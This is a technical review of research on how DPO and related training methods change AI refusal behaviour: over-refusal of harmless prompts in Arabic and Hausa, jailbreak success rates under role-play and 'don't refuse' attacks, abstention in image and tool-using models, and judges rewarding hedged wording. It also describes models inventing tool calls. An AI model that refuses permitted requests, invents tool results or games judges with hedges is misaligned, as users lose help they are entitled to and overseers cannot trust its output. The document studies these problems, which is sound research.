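Filtering can only keep the model from learning compliance from the data, while a strong enough correction can raise refusal above its level after SFT. Reward shaping was the only repair that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in general ability. But someone must decide in advance to protect refusal, and how strongly.

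## Refusing harmful but not harmless requests in Arabic and Hausa

A model can keep all its refusals of harmful requests by refusing more of everything, so preference training needs to preserve those refusals without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Two studies from 2026, one of Arabic and one of Hausa, measured refusals of both kinds of request after SFT and after DPO. In Arabic, the same DPO data made some models refuse more and others less. The Hausa results look better than the Arabic ones, but they depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a refusal.

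### How researchers measure over-refusal

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because few models refuse obviously harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 such requests, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another sets violence in a video game, and another asks for the private details of fictional characters. *XSTest* also has 200 harmful requests, made by slightly editing the harmless ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person, so a model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong.

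*OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts. Its creators generated 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, rewrote each five ways, and kept the versions that passed a moderation step as safe. The early models Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 refused 73% and 49% of these prompts. A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on it partly result from this selection.

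A model's over-refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones. In one partial refusal, the model objected to "killing time" at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time there. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38% if only full refusals count, 48.8% if a partial refusal counts as half, and 59.6% if it counts as a whole one. Researchers count partial refusals differently. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) counts them as half, while *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) has a model judge answer yes or no to whether the reply refused or significantly avoided helping.

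Reading replies by hand is slow, so most studies automate it. String matching looks for stock openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes little compute, but it wrongly counted a GPT-4 reply as a refusal because the reply began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". A model judge can assess the whole reply, though the GPT-4 judge that Röttger and colleagues tried missed most partial refusals. The table shows the share of prompts that each method counted as fully or partially refused.

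| Refusals (%) | Llama 2, safe prompts | Llama 2, unsafe prompts | Mistral 7B, safe prompts | Mistral 7B, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 59.6 | 100 | 18.8 | 96.5 |
| String matching | 48.4 | 98.0 | 15.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 judge | 36.0 | 85.0 | 9.6 | 68.5 |

Both models had a system prompt that stressed safety. All three methods ranked the five set-ups in the same order on safe prompts, so a crude method can find large differences between models. It is much less reliable for detecting a change of a few points.

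Llama 2 refused all of the unsafe prompts, but it also refused too many of the safe ones. Mistral 7B without its system prompt refused fewer than 2% of the safe prompts, but only 36% of the unsafe ones.

Even when both refusal rates are known, it can be hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful and 10% of harmless test prompts, and training raises these rates to 90% and 20%. The rate rose twice as much for harmful prompts, but if only 1% of real requests are harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the training adds 20 correct refusals and 990 mistaken ones. The 990 is probably a large overestimate for ordinary traffic, since the harmless test prompts were picked to look harmful. Still, a developer needs some idea of how common each kind of request is, and how bad each kind of error is, before choosing between the two models.

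### The same DPO data, different results in Arabic

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, used SFT and DPO to train five models that can write Arabic, and tested them on AraSafe, a set of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. In their tables, B is the refusal rate on harmless ("benign") prompts and H is the refusal rate on harmful ones, so a good model has a low B and a high H.

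When Zbib and colleagues used only refusals for SFT, three of the models refused at least 96% of harmless prompts after ten training steps. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers fixed this. For each model, they tried several mixtures and selected a run with a low B among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. The selected mixture was 5% refusals for four of the models and 20% for Fanar, a model built for Arabic.

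DPO then used 20,000 preference pairs at β = 0.1. Half had harmful prompts, with a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The other half had harmless prompts and came in two versions. Version 1 ranked two helpful answers, while version 2 ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, which should discourage over-refusal directly. These are the results with version 2:

| Refusal rate, harmless / harmful (%) | Original model | After SFT | After DPO |
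|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 29.7 / 97.5 (estimate) |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

Zbib and colleagues estimated Fanar's last entry by taking its measured version 1 result (30.1% and 97.2%) and adding the median difference between the two versions in the other four models. The version 1 result suggests that Fanar became more prone to refuse, as Llama did, but the estimated figures in the table shouldn't count as separate evidence.

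Llama and Qwen 3B had almost the same refusal rates after SFT and then went through DPO with the same data and settings. Llama began to refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests, and Qwen 3B began to refuse fewer. So a developer can't predict the effect of DPO from a model's refusal rates beforehand. The cause must be something else about the models, which the study doesn't identify. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because three version 2 runs on Llama, with the data file in different orders, all gave harmless refusal rates of 31.3% or 31.4%. Version 1 was less stable, with rates of 28.3%, 29.5% and 74.8% in three Llama runs.

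The pairs meant to discourage over-refusal had surprisingly little effect. Between comparable runs, switching from version 1 to version 2 lowered refusals of harmless prompts by about one point in ALLaM and Qwen 7B, left Qwen 3B unchanged and raised Llama's by three points. The harmless prompts came from a general Arabic preference collection, so few of them may have looked harmful. A model could learn to answer such prompts and still refuse borderline ones.

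Subtracting a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from its refusal rate on harmful ones gives a rough score for how well it separates the two. SFT raised this score in all five models. DPO then lowered it in three of the four models with measured results and raised it only in Qwen 7B, from 73.8 to 75.8. The comparison slightly favours SFT, because Zbib and colleagues chose the SFT runs by their results on the same test prompts.

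Measurement error is also larger than some of these changes. A model judge, Qwen3Guard, classified replies as refusals or non-refusals, and two people checked 300 of the replies. On a balanced part of that sample, the two rates were 16.7% and 82.0% using the judge's labels, but 23.3% and 76.7% using the final human labels. If the judge makes similar mistakes at every stage, the direction of a change could still be right, but the models separate the two kinds of prompt less well than the table suggests.

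A reply that fails to refuse a harmful prompt isn't always harmful. In the human check, 44 replies to harmful prompts did not effectively refuse, and 25 of those were harmful. The rest were mixed or confused, or safely redirected the user.

Refusals also depended on how the user wrote Arabic. On a separate set of prompts, the original Qwen 3B refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic, but only 22.9% of versions in Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters. SFT raised the Arabizi figure to just 34.8%. Most of the harmful SFT prompts were machine translations into Modern Standard Arabic, so they can't have helped much with Arabizi.

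### Fewer false refusals in Hausa, or a model that lost its Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to refuse in Hausa, a major West African language. They translated 10,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English safety dataset, and had people correct 3,000 of them. They trained one version with SFT on only the corrected pairs and another on all 10,000, then applied DPO to each. They tested the models on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, and used Gemini to judge the replies.

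| | Harmful "refused" | Harmless refused | Helpfulness score | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected pairs | 100% | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| DPO, corrected pairs | 100% | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all pairs | 100% | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| DPO, all pairs | 100% | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

DPO seems to have sharply reduced false refusals without reducing refusals of harmful requests, but made the replies less fluent. Gemini rated the language of 94% to 95% of the DPO models' replies to harmful prompts as low quality. The quality score gives one point for a high rating and half a point for a medium one, then averages over replies.

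The 100% figures mean only that Gemini found no harmful replies, not that the models always refused. Gemini labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and Lemofouet and colleagues counted every safe reply as a refusal, even if it had no usable content. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model and both DPO models produced garbled text about the shop, which the paper's examples mark as "no refusal". The false-refusal rate has a similar problem because it includes non-answers.

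Lemofouet and colleagues attribute both DPO results to the loss function. They argue that DPO makes refusals more precise by widening the gap between refusing and complying, but does not reward fluent writing because it rewards only a relative preference.

The first part doesn't fit the data. The training prompts came from harm categories, and the chosen response was a safe one. Training the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers on those prompts should not make it answer harmless questions more often. If anything, false refusals should have stayed high or risen, as they did in the Arabic Llama model even though its training included harmless prompts.

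The second part is true of the loss, but it explains only why DPO might fail to improve fluency, not why the quality score fell from 0.350 to 0.036, almost wiping out what SFT had taught. Likelihood displacement could in principle cause this drop by moving probability from both responses to garbled text. But Lemofouet and colleagues say that the 7,000 uncorrected pairs contrast two safe responses, the kind of pair that caused the most trouble in the Princeton experiment. Adding them should have made displacement worse, yet the DPO model trained on all the pairs scored slightly higher on quality than the one trained without them.

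A simpler explanation is that the DPO models had lost, or never contained, the changes made by SFT. They are close to the original model on every measure in the table, even though the two SFT models they supposedly started from were quite different. In the sample replies about *dahu*, a food made from millet, the original model and both DPO models also answered in Chinese, while both SFT models gave incorrect answers in Hausa. If the reference model is the SFT model, DPO's loss has no term that would pull a model back to its state before SFT.

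Lemofouet and colleagues used LoRA, which trains added weights, so it's easy to start DPO from the wrong model or leave out the SFT weights when testing. The paper doesn't show that either mistake happened. Testing the DPO model before its first update would show whether one did, since its scores should match the SFT model's. Until someone does that, the fall in false refusals to 11% is weak evidence about DPO.

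The SFT results are easier to trust. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected pairs lowered false refusals from 40.5% to 24.5% and improved the language, so more data helped even though the added translations were worse.

### DPO and activation steering with the same data

Preference training isn't the only way to use pairs of safe and unsafe responses. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations while it writes. Guan and colleagues compared DPO with three steering methods, using the same 5,406 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF for each:

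- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe responses.
- Probe-based steering trains a linear probe to separate the two kinds of response and adds the direction it finds.
- Flow steering trains a small network to move activations from unsafe towards safe ones, so the change can depend on the input.

The first three columns show refusals of XSTest's safe prompts. The last shows how often a role-play jailbreak called AIM succeeded, averaged over the three models.

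| (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | AIM attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 47.6 | 10.8 | 3.2 | 41.1 |
| DPO | 69.2 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| CAA | 50.0 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 40.7 |
| Probe-based | 46.0 | 10.8 | 4.0 | 40.9 |
| Flow | 63.2 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 30.8 |

On average, DPO raised over-refusal from 20.5% to 27.7%, but nearly all of the increase came from the smallest model. The other two changed by only five prompts out of 250 in each direction. CAA and probe-based steering had little effect on the models overall, so over-refusal hardly changed. Flow steering had about the same average over-refusal as DPO (28.1%) but stopped far fewer attacks, so DPO made better use of this data.

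But Flow's result depends on which layer it changes. Guan and colleagues chose the layer by attack success alone, and a different layer later gave Llama fewer successful attacks and less over-refusal. Flow also did better than DPO with very little data. With 200 pairs on the smallest model, an attack that tells the model not to refuse succeeded 27.4% of the time under Flow and 33.5% under DPO.

The choice of pairs mattered for DPO too. All 5,406 pairs contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, and they come from a larger set of 63,094 that also includes other comparisons. When Llama was trained on the full set, the same "don't refuse" attack succeeded 12.5% of the time, and over-refusal was 9.2%. With only the contrasting pairs, the rates were 0% and 8.8%. The smaller set therefore gave better protection without more over-refusal. Much as in the Princeton experiment, clear contrasts worked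 better than a much larger mixed dataset.

Lower over-refusal can also be a sign that a model has become easier to attack. After Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the DPO models on 20,000 ordinary instructions, average over-refusal fell to 17.5%, below that of the original models, but the success rate of the AIM attack rose from 2.7% to 43.6%.

### Holding refusal-related attention heads in place

DPO can make a model that rarely refuses harmless requests refuse them often. Ju and Shimada (*DPO-AHR*, 2026) therefore tried to limit how much it changes the attention heads involved in refusing. Attention heads are the units in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. For each of 50 harmful prompts, Ju and Shimada ranked the heads by how strongly their outputs aligned with the refusal direction, then selected the 100 heads that ranked near the top most often.

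DPO-AHR adds a penalty when the outputs of those heads drift from the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big\|o_i^{\theta}(x) - o_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of heads and $o_i(x)$ is the output of head $i$ at the end of the prompt. Unlike DPO's reference term, the penalty applies to the model's state before it writes anything, so it can restrain a general tendency to refuse.

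Ju and Shimada trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with β and λ both set to 0.1. They used GPT-4.1 to judge the model's responses to JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them.

| | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Same, with a claim of educational purpose | Perplexity |
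|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3% | 4% | 21% | 12.5 |
| DPO | 31% | 1% | 1% | 26.2 |
| DPO-AHR | 15% | 3% | 2% | 20.2 |

The penalty halved the refusals of harmless requests and kept most of the protection against the simple jailbreak in the third column. The trade-off is still poor for plain requests. Compared with the original model, DPO-AHR refused 12 more harmless requests out of 100 and gave one fewer unsafe reply.

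It's not clear that the choice of heads made the difference. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, more than doubled under DPO, which suggests that the training was too aggressive. DPO-AHR also reduced that damage, so the penalty may have worked by restraining training overall. A lower learning rate, or the same penalty on 100 random heads, might have worked as well, but Ju and Shimada don't report either comparison. They switched heads off to check their ranking, but removing 100 disrupted the model too much to show whether the lower half of their list had a special role in refusal.

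### Choosing pairs that differ from one another

DOG-DPO keeps the loss unchanged and chooses which pairs to train on. Zhang and colleagues pooled 259,000 preference pairs from five safety datasets and selected 30,000. Like Goodfire, they represented each pair by the difference between the model's average activations on the two responses. They looked for pairs whose differences were large and varied.

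To do this, they turned each difference into a list of features, with strength $q_i$, and measured the similarity $K_{ij}$ of every two lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The method adds pairs one at a time to make the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix $L$ large, where $L$ has entries $L_{ij} = q_i q_j K_{ij}$ for the selected pairs. For two pairs of strength 1 with similarity $K$, the determinant is $1 - K^2$, which is 0.99 if $K$ is 0.1 but 0.19 if $K$ is 0.9, so a near-duplicate adds little. A small extra term favours strong pairs.

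Zhang and colleagues then trained two models with DPO and tested them on XSTest. Attack resistance is the average share of jailbreak attempts that failed.

| Training pairs | Over-refusal, Gemma 3 1B | Attack resistance, Gemma 3 1B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.2 3B | Attack resistance, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.8% | 61.6% | 12.8% | 74.6% |
| 30,000 at random | 24.4% | 69.2% | 16.0% | 81.1% |
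| 30,000 chosen by DEITA | 18.6% | 67.7% | 11.9% | 82.9% |
| 30,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 22.3% | 77.3% | 15.7% | 96.6% |
| All 259,000 | 25.0% | 74.4% | 16.3% | 97.7% |

Llama resisted attacks far better when trained on the selected pairs than on random ones, and it over-refused about as often. This is good evidence that the extra resistance didn't come from refusing everything more often. The evidence that selection reduces over-refusal is much weaker. Llama's over-refusal rate was only 0.6 points lower than with all the data, a difference of less than two prompts out of 250. Zhang and colleagues write that on Gemma their method over-refused less than every other DPO-trained model, but their results show lower rates for DEITA, which selects pairs by a model's quality scores, and for a version of DOG-DPO without the determinant.

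DOG-DPO's features may explain why the method does little about over-refusal. It squares the numbers that describe a pair's direction, which removes their signs, so a pair where refusing is preferred to answering gets the same features as one where answering is preferred by the same amount. The method can pick a varied set of pairs, but its features don't show which of them would teach the model to refuse less. Goodfire's score keeps the sign, so a developer could use it to look for pairs that push towards refusal, then check by hand which of their prompts are harmless.

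## Declining to answer when the evidence is missing

A model can often recognise a harmful request from its wording, but the wording of a question doesn't show whether the model has the evidence to answer it. For example, "What is the item on the table for?" can be answered from one photograph but not from another. A model trained to decline when the photograph doesn't contain the answer might learn to check the photograph, or to decline all questions of that kind. Both habits raise the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, so a test can distinguish them only if it also includes similar questions that the model should answer.

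### Four objectives on questions an image can't answer

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (October 2026) compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, using three small open models that accept images: InternVL3 2B, InternVL3 8B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They trained the models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 questions about 176 new images.

The 900 questions come from the *MoHoBench* benchmark (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025). Some need context that the image lacks, such as what event a group of dressed-up dogs is attending. Others have a false premise, such as a question about the pepperoni on a broccoli pizza, or are too vague to answer. About a third are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a lone giraffe prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging. A user who asks that presumably wants a discussion, so an ideal model might not decline all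 900.

A model judge, Qwen3.5, put each reply into one of four classes:

- An attempted answer, which includes hedged answers.
- An evidence-based refusal, which cites missing evidence, a false premise, unclear wording or a judgement that an image can't settle.
- A safety-based refusal, which calls the request harmful or disallowed.
- A generic refusal, which gives no clear reason.

The second class corresponds to abstention, but the label depends on the reason the reply states. A model that had memorised a stock phrase about insufficient evidence would therefore get the same label as one that had examined the image. The judge also flagged mixed replies, which both decline and try to answer.

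Suresh and colleagues asked the unmodified models each question with no added instruction and with each of three instructions, placed either before or after the question, for seven conditions in all. The first instruction was to decline if the image lacked evidence. The second was to decline only unsafe requests, which served as a control because the questions were harmless. The third, which gave no reason, was to decline anything that "should not be answered". They tested the trained models only with no instruction and with the evidence instruction before the question.

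Since the image and question stayed the same, individual replies could be tracked as well as totals. The safety instruction before the question changed Qwen's total refusal rate by only 1.6 points, but 21.8% of its replies moved to a different class. DPO on the 2-billion-parameter model turned answers into refusals on 27.4% of the questions and refusals into answers on 0.9%.

| Declined (%), without / with the evidence instruction | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
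|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.9 / 40.9 | 26.6 / 65.4 | 34.7 / 65.0 |
| SFT | 87.7 / 99.7 | 90.3 / 98.3 | 94.9 / 99.9 |
| ORPO | 83.9 / 99.1 | 87.3 / 96.7 | 94.2 / 99.6 |
| DPO | 40.4 / 75.1 | 31.1 / 70.4 | 88.7 / 92.8 |
| SimPO | 20.0 / 48.2 | 27.7 / 68.2 | 38.9 / 69.8 |

DPO's effect varied widely between models. On InternVL3 8B, DPO alone added less than 5 points, while the instruction alone added 39. On the 2B model, DPO and the instruction each added about 27 points.

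Many of the extra refusals also contained an attempt at an answer. With SFT and the evidence instruction, the 2B model declined 897 of the 900 questions, but the judge flagged 277 replies as mixed, so at least 274 of the refusals were mixed. Mixed replies were most common with ORPO on the same model without the instruction, at 33.2%. If they don't count as refusals, ORPO's refusal rate there falls from 83.9% to between 51% and 67%, which is still above DPO's.

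### The ranking doesn't follow the reference model

In all three models, SFT led to the most refusals, followed by ORPO, DPO and SimPO. Only DPO uses a reference model, and it ranks between ORPO and SimPO, so having a reference model can't explain the order.

SFT and ORPO directly raise the probability of the chosen refusal, while DPO and SimPO do not, which could explain why SFT and ORPO come first. The methods may also simply have changed the models by different amounts. Suresh and colleagues tested each model on 650 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. On InternVL3 8B, SFT changed whether the answer was correct on 40 questions, ORPO on 33, DPO on 16 and SimPO on 2. The order was the same in the other two models. MMMU doesn't test abstention, so SimPO probably had little effect of any kind on these models.

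A low learning rate could explain SimPO's weak result in Suresh and colleagues' 2026 study, but their appendices don't list learning rates. In an earlier study of the same four objectives, Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate for SimPO that was a tenth of DPO's and a twentieth of SFT's. SimPO still raised the refusal rate of the older InternVL2.5 2B from 14.3% to 83.0%, compared with 89.5% for DPO, 96.9% for ORPO and 98.7% for SFT. The order was the same as in the later study, but SimPO was much closer to the rest. On InternVL2.5 8B, DPO, ORPO and SFT all reached between 95% and 97%. SimPO's weak result in 2026 therefore isn't a general property of its loss, and neither is DPO's weak result on InternVL3 8B.

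Models that declined more often didn't give better reasons for declining. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the reasons from 1 to 10. On the 2B model, the average was 6.8 after DPO, 5.1 after SimPO, 4.3 after ORPO and 3.6 after SFT. Of DPO, ORPO and SFT, SFT led to the most refusals and DPO the fewest. The unmodified model averaged 6.5, though only on the 14% of questions it declined.

### What happened on answerable questions

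To check whether training had made the models decline everything, Suresh and colleagues asked each one to "Explain what is in the image" for all 176 test images. None of the 12 trained models declined any of these requests. Accuracy on MMMU changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

These results rule out blanket refusal, but not over-refusal of questions like those in the training data. A request for a description is very different from a question about what an object is for or why an animal is standing somewhere. A model could decline every question about purposes or reasons, even when the image contained the evidence needed to answer, and still pass both tests. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched answerable questions.

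### A direction for declining

Suresh and colleagues also looked for abstention in the unmodified models' activations. They used a separate set of unanswerable questions, some of which each model had declined on its own and some of which it had answered. As with the refusal direction, they computed the difference between the two groups' average activations (declined minus answered), after matching the groups by question category. They then added this difference to the model's activations as it processed the test questions and wrote its replies.

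Steering raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and prompt condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. Neither a random direction of the same strength nor one built from shuffled labels reliably raised them in the two conditions tested. The steered models still described every image when asked, and their MMMU accuracy barely changed.

Both groups of questions were unanswerable, so the direction separates declining from answering rather than missing evidence from sufficient evidence. Steering along it can make a model abstain more often, but this does not show that the model can distinguish when it should abstain. Suresh and colleagues also did not steer the models trained with SFT or DPO, so it is unclear whether either method works through the same direction.

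### The circuit experiment: ORPO declines too much

*From Mirage to Grounding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) includes matched answerable cases in both training and testing. It studies models that turn circuit diagrams into Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Each prompt contains a diagram and a header that names the circuit's inputs and outputs, and these names often reveal the circuit's function. GPT-5.4 wrote correct code for 45.5% of the test circuits when given the diagrams and 47.9% when given blank images instead.

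Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B on real diagrams, about half of them with meaningless names such as "val_0". After this SFT stage, the model still wrote code that compiled for 88% of the blank images. They then applied ORPO to three kinds of preference pair:

| Image in the prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagram | Code | Refusal | 40% |
| Blank | Refusal | Code | 30% |
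| Diagram of another circuit | Refusal | Code | 30% |

Equal shares in the training mixture had made the model decline too often, because refusal was the chosen response in two thirds of the pairs. With the adjusted mixture, standard ORPO still declined 9.0% of valid diagrams with ordinary names and 7.2% of those with meaningless names. It declined at least 98% of blank images.

#### Unequal gradients on short and long responses

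Yang and colleagues attribute the mistaken refusals to length. The first few tokens largely determine whether a response will be code or a refusal. Because ORPO averages log-probabilities, these tokens count for less in long code than in a short refusal. Their variant, decision-focused ORPO (D-ORPO), gives each of the first $K$ tokens a weight of $\alpha$ and every other token a weight of 1. In a response of $T$ tokens, the opening's share of the total weight is

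$$\phi(T) = \frac{\alpha K}{\alpha K + T - K}$$

Let $T_c$ be the length of the code and $T_r$ the length of the refusal. The imbalance between their openings is

$$\Gamma(\alpha) = \frac{\phi(T_r)}{\phi(T_c)} = \frac{\alpha K + T_c - K}{\alpha K + T_r - K}$$

In standard ORPO, where $\alpha = 1$, the ratio is $T_c/T_r$. Its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ has the same sign as $T_r - T_c$, which is negative because the refusal is shorter. As $\alpha$ grows, the ratio falls and approaches 1.

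Suppose the refusal has 80 tokens, the code has 400, and $K$ is 8. Under standard ORPO, the opening carries 10% of the refusal's weight and 2% of the code's, a ratio of 5. With $\alpha = 2$, the shares rise to 18.2% and 3.9%, and the ratio falls to 4.6.

The proof is correct, but it covers only the size of the push on the opening tokens, not its direction. When the diagram is valid, ORPO's preference term lowers the probability of the refusal's opening, and the refusal's short length strengthens this effect. The bias towards refusal is clearer in ORPO's SFT term, which only raises the probability of chosen responses and does so more strongly for the opening of a short refusal than for the opening of long code.

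#### What the extra weight gains and loses

Yang and colleagues settled on $K = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. In cells with two figures, the first is for ordinary names and the second is for meaningless ones.

| (%) | ORPO | D-ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Valid diagrams declined | 9.0 / 7.2 | 1.2 / 0.0 |
| Blank images declined | 98.2 / 98.8 | 92.8 / 97.6 |
| Mismatched diagrams declined | 99.9 | 81.1 |
| Correct code from valid diagrams | 44.3 / 38.3 | 46.1 / 42.5 |

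With ordinary names, D-ORPO made 13 fewer mistaken refusals on 167 circuits but wrote code for 9 more blank images. Its ability to decline fell further on mismatched diagrams, where it failed to decline almost a fifth of the time. Yang and colleagues consider this a minor risk because under 1% of the mismatched cases led to code that passed the tests, but users without tests to run can't catch the faulty code this way.

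The gain in correct code is less certain than the drop in mistaken refusals. Elsewhere, the paper reports scores of 41.9% and 40.7% for standard ORPO, so D-ORPO's lead could be from about 2 to 4 points in either setting.

The results also fit the length explanation only loosely. In the 80-token example, doubling the weight barely changes the imbalance, yet mistaken refusals fell by 87% with ordinary names. A weight of 20 would cut the ratio to 2.4, but in the experiment it left mistaken refusals at 1.2% and 2.4% and lowered refusal of blank images to 75.5% with ordinary names. Widening the window to $K = 16$ also gave worse results, as the model declined 4.2% of valid diagrams with ordinary names and only 84.4% of blank images. Yang and colleagues compared these settings on the test circuits with one training seed, so the figures for the chosen setting probably overstate its performance somewhat.

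### Honest abstention when a tool is missing

A model that uses outside tools may lack evidence that only a tool could supply. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with requests that a model could fulfil only with a particular tool, such as finding a restaurant's address, and withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. A judge model counted a reply as a hallucination if it invented or misused a tool, or answered as though it had the information.

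One study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B to reason before calling tools. This doubled the model's reward on tool tasks but made it hallucinate far more. The study then tested two remedies, DPO and an instruction not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide.

| | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
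| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With the instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

In DPO pairs where the tool was missing, the chosen response admitted this and the rejected one made up a call and its result. In pairs where the tool was available, the chosen response used it and the rejected one needlessly declined.

DPO reversed about 62% of the rise in hallucination that reinforcement learning had caused, but it also removed about 48% of the gain in reward. The final model still hallucinated more than the original but was better at the tasks. The instruction had almost no effect, although it had a large effect on the image models.

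One DPO run can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the model less useful. They don't say how many pairs of each kind they used, and a different balance might have reduced usefulness less. They also don't report how often the DPO model declined when it had the right tool, so it is unclear whether the reward fell because the model declined needlessly or because it used tools less well.

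### What a pair set needs to teach when to abstain

The circuit pairs are the best design of the three. For a given header, the same code and the same refusal appear in all three kinds of pair, and only the image determines which is better. A model that ignored the image would see refusal preferred 60% of the time. The best it could do on a loss of the form $-\log \sigma(z)$, which DPO and ORPO's preference term share, is

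$$-0.6 \log 0.6 - 0.4 \log 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

A model that treats both responses as equally good has a loss of 0.693, so learning to decline more often hardly reduces the loss. To reduce it much further, the model has to use the image. If refusal were the chosen response in every pair, a model could bring the loss close to zero without using any images.

Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal differently. They mixed 5,000 refusal pairs with 5,000 general pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to image models' responses. The general pairs help preserve ordinary image description, but they weren't built to contrast an answer with a needless refusal. A model could do well on both sets by declining questions that resemble the refusal pairs and describing images carefully otherwise. Such a model would also pass the description test that Suresh and colleagues used.

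The answerable cases should be hard to tell from the unanswerable ones. A blank image is easy to spot, and Yang and colleagues suggest training on harder mismatches where the diagram and header partly agree. A lack of borderline prompts may also be why the Arabic pairs did little to reduce over-refusal.

All three teams contrast declining with answering or with inventing a tool call, but none describes deliberately rejecting replies that decline and then guess. This may be one reason such replies were so common in the image models. A developer could add them as rejected responses, each paired with a chosen response that only declines.

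## How DPO taught an image-description model to hedge

A model that isn't sure what an image shows can still answer but signal its doubt, for example with "there appears to be a bottle on the table". In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues found that DPO can make a model do this far more often if the labeller favours cautious wording. They traced the effect from judges' scores through preference labels to the output of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that answers questions about images.

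### Judges gave the hedged versions higher scores

Liang and colleagues took 96 of the original model's responses to MMHal-Bench, which tests whether a model describes things that aren't in the image. They used eight text-replacement rules to turn assertions into hedges, such as "there is" into "there appears to be". They also added an opening phrase ("Based on the visual information in the image") and a closing sentence with no checkable content. Three judge models then scored both versions using the benchmark's usual prompts.

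| Judge | Score, original | Score, edited | Flagged as hallucinated, original | Flagged as hallucinated, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.5% | 60.4% |

The scores rose by 0.17 to 0.20, or about 8%, and all three increases were statistically significant. Flagging changed by only one to three responses per judge.

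Because every response got all the edits at once, the test can't show how much of the increase came from hedging. The edits added no new claims, but the hedges slightly weakened existing ones, since "there appears to be a bottle" commits the speaker to less than "there is a bottle". The judges flagged more than half of the original responses, so many of the hedges must have softened false statements, and a judge could reasonably treat a softened falsehood as a smaller mistake. A fairer test would add only hedges and report the scores for true and false statements separately.

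### From the labels to the model's wording

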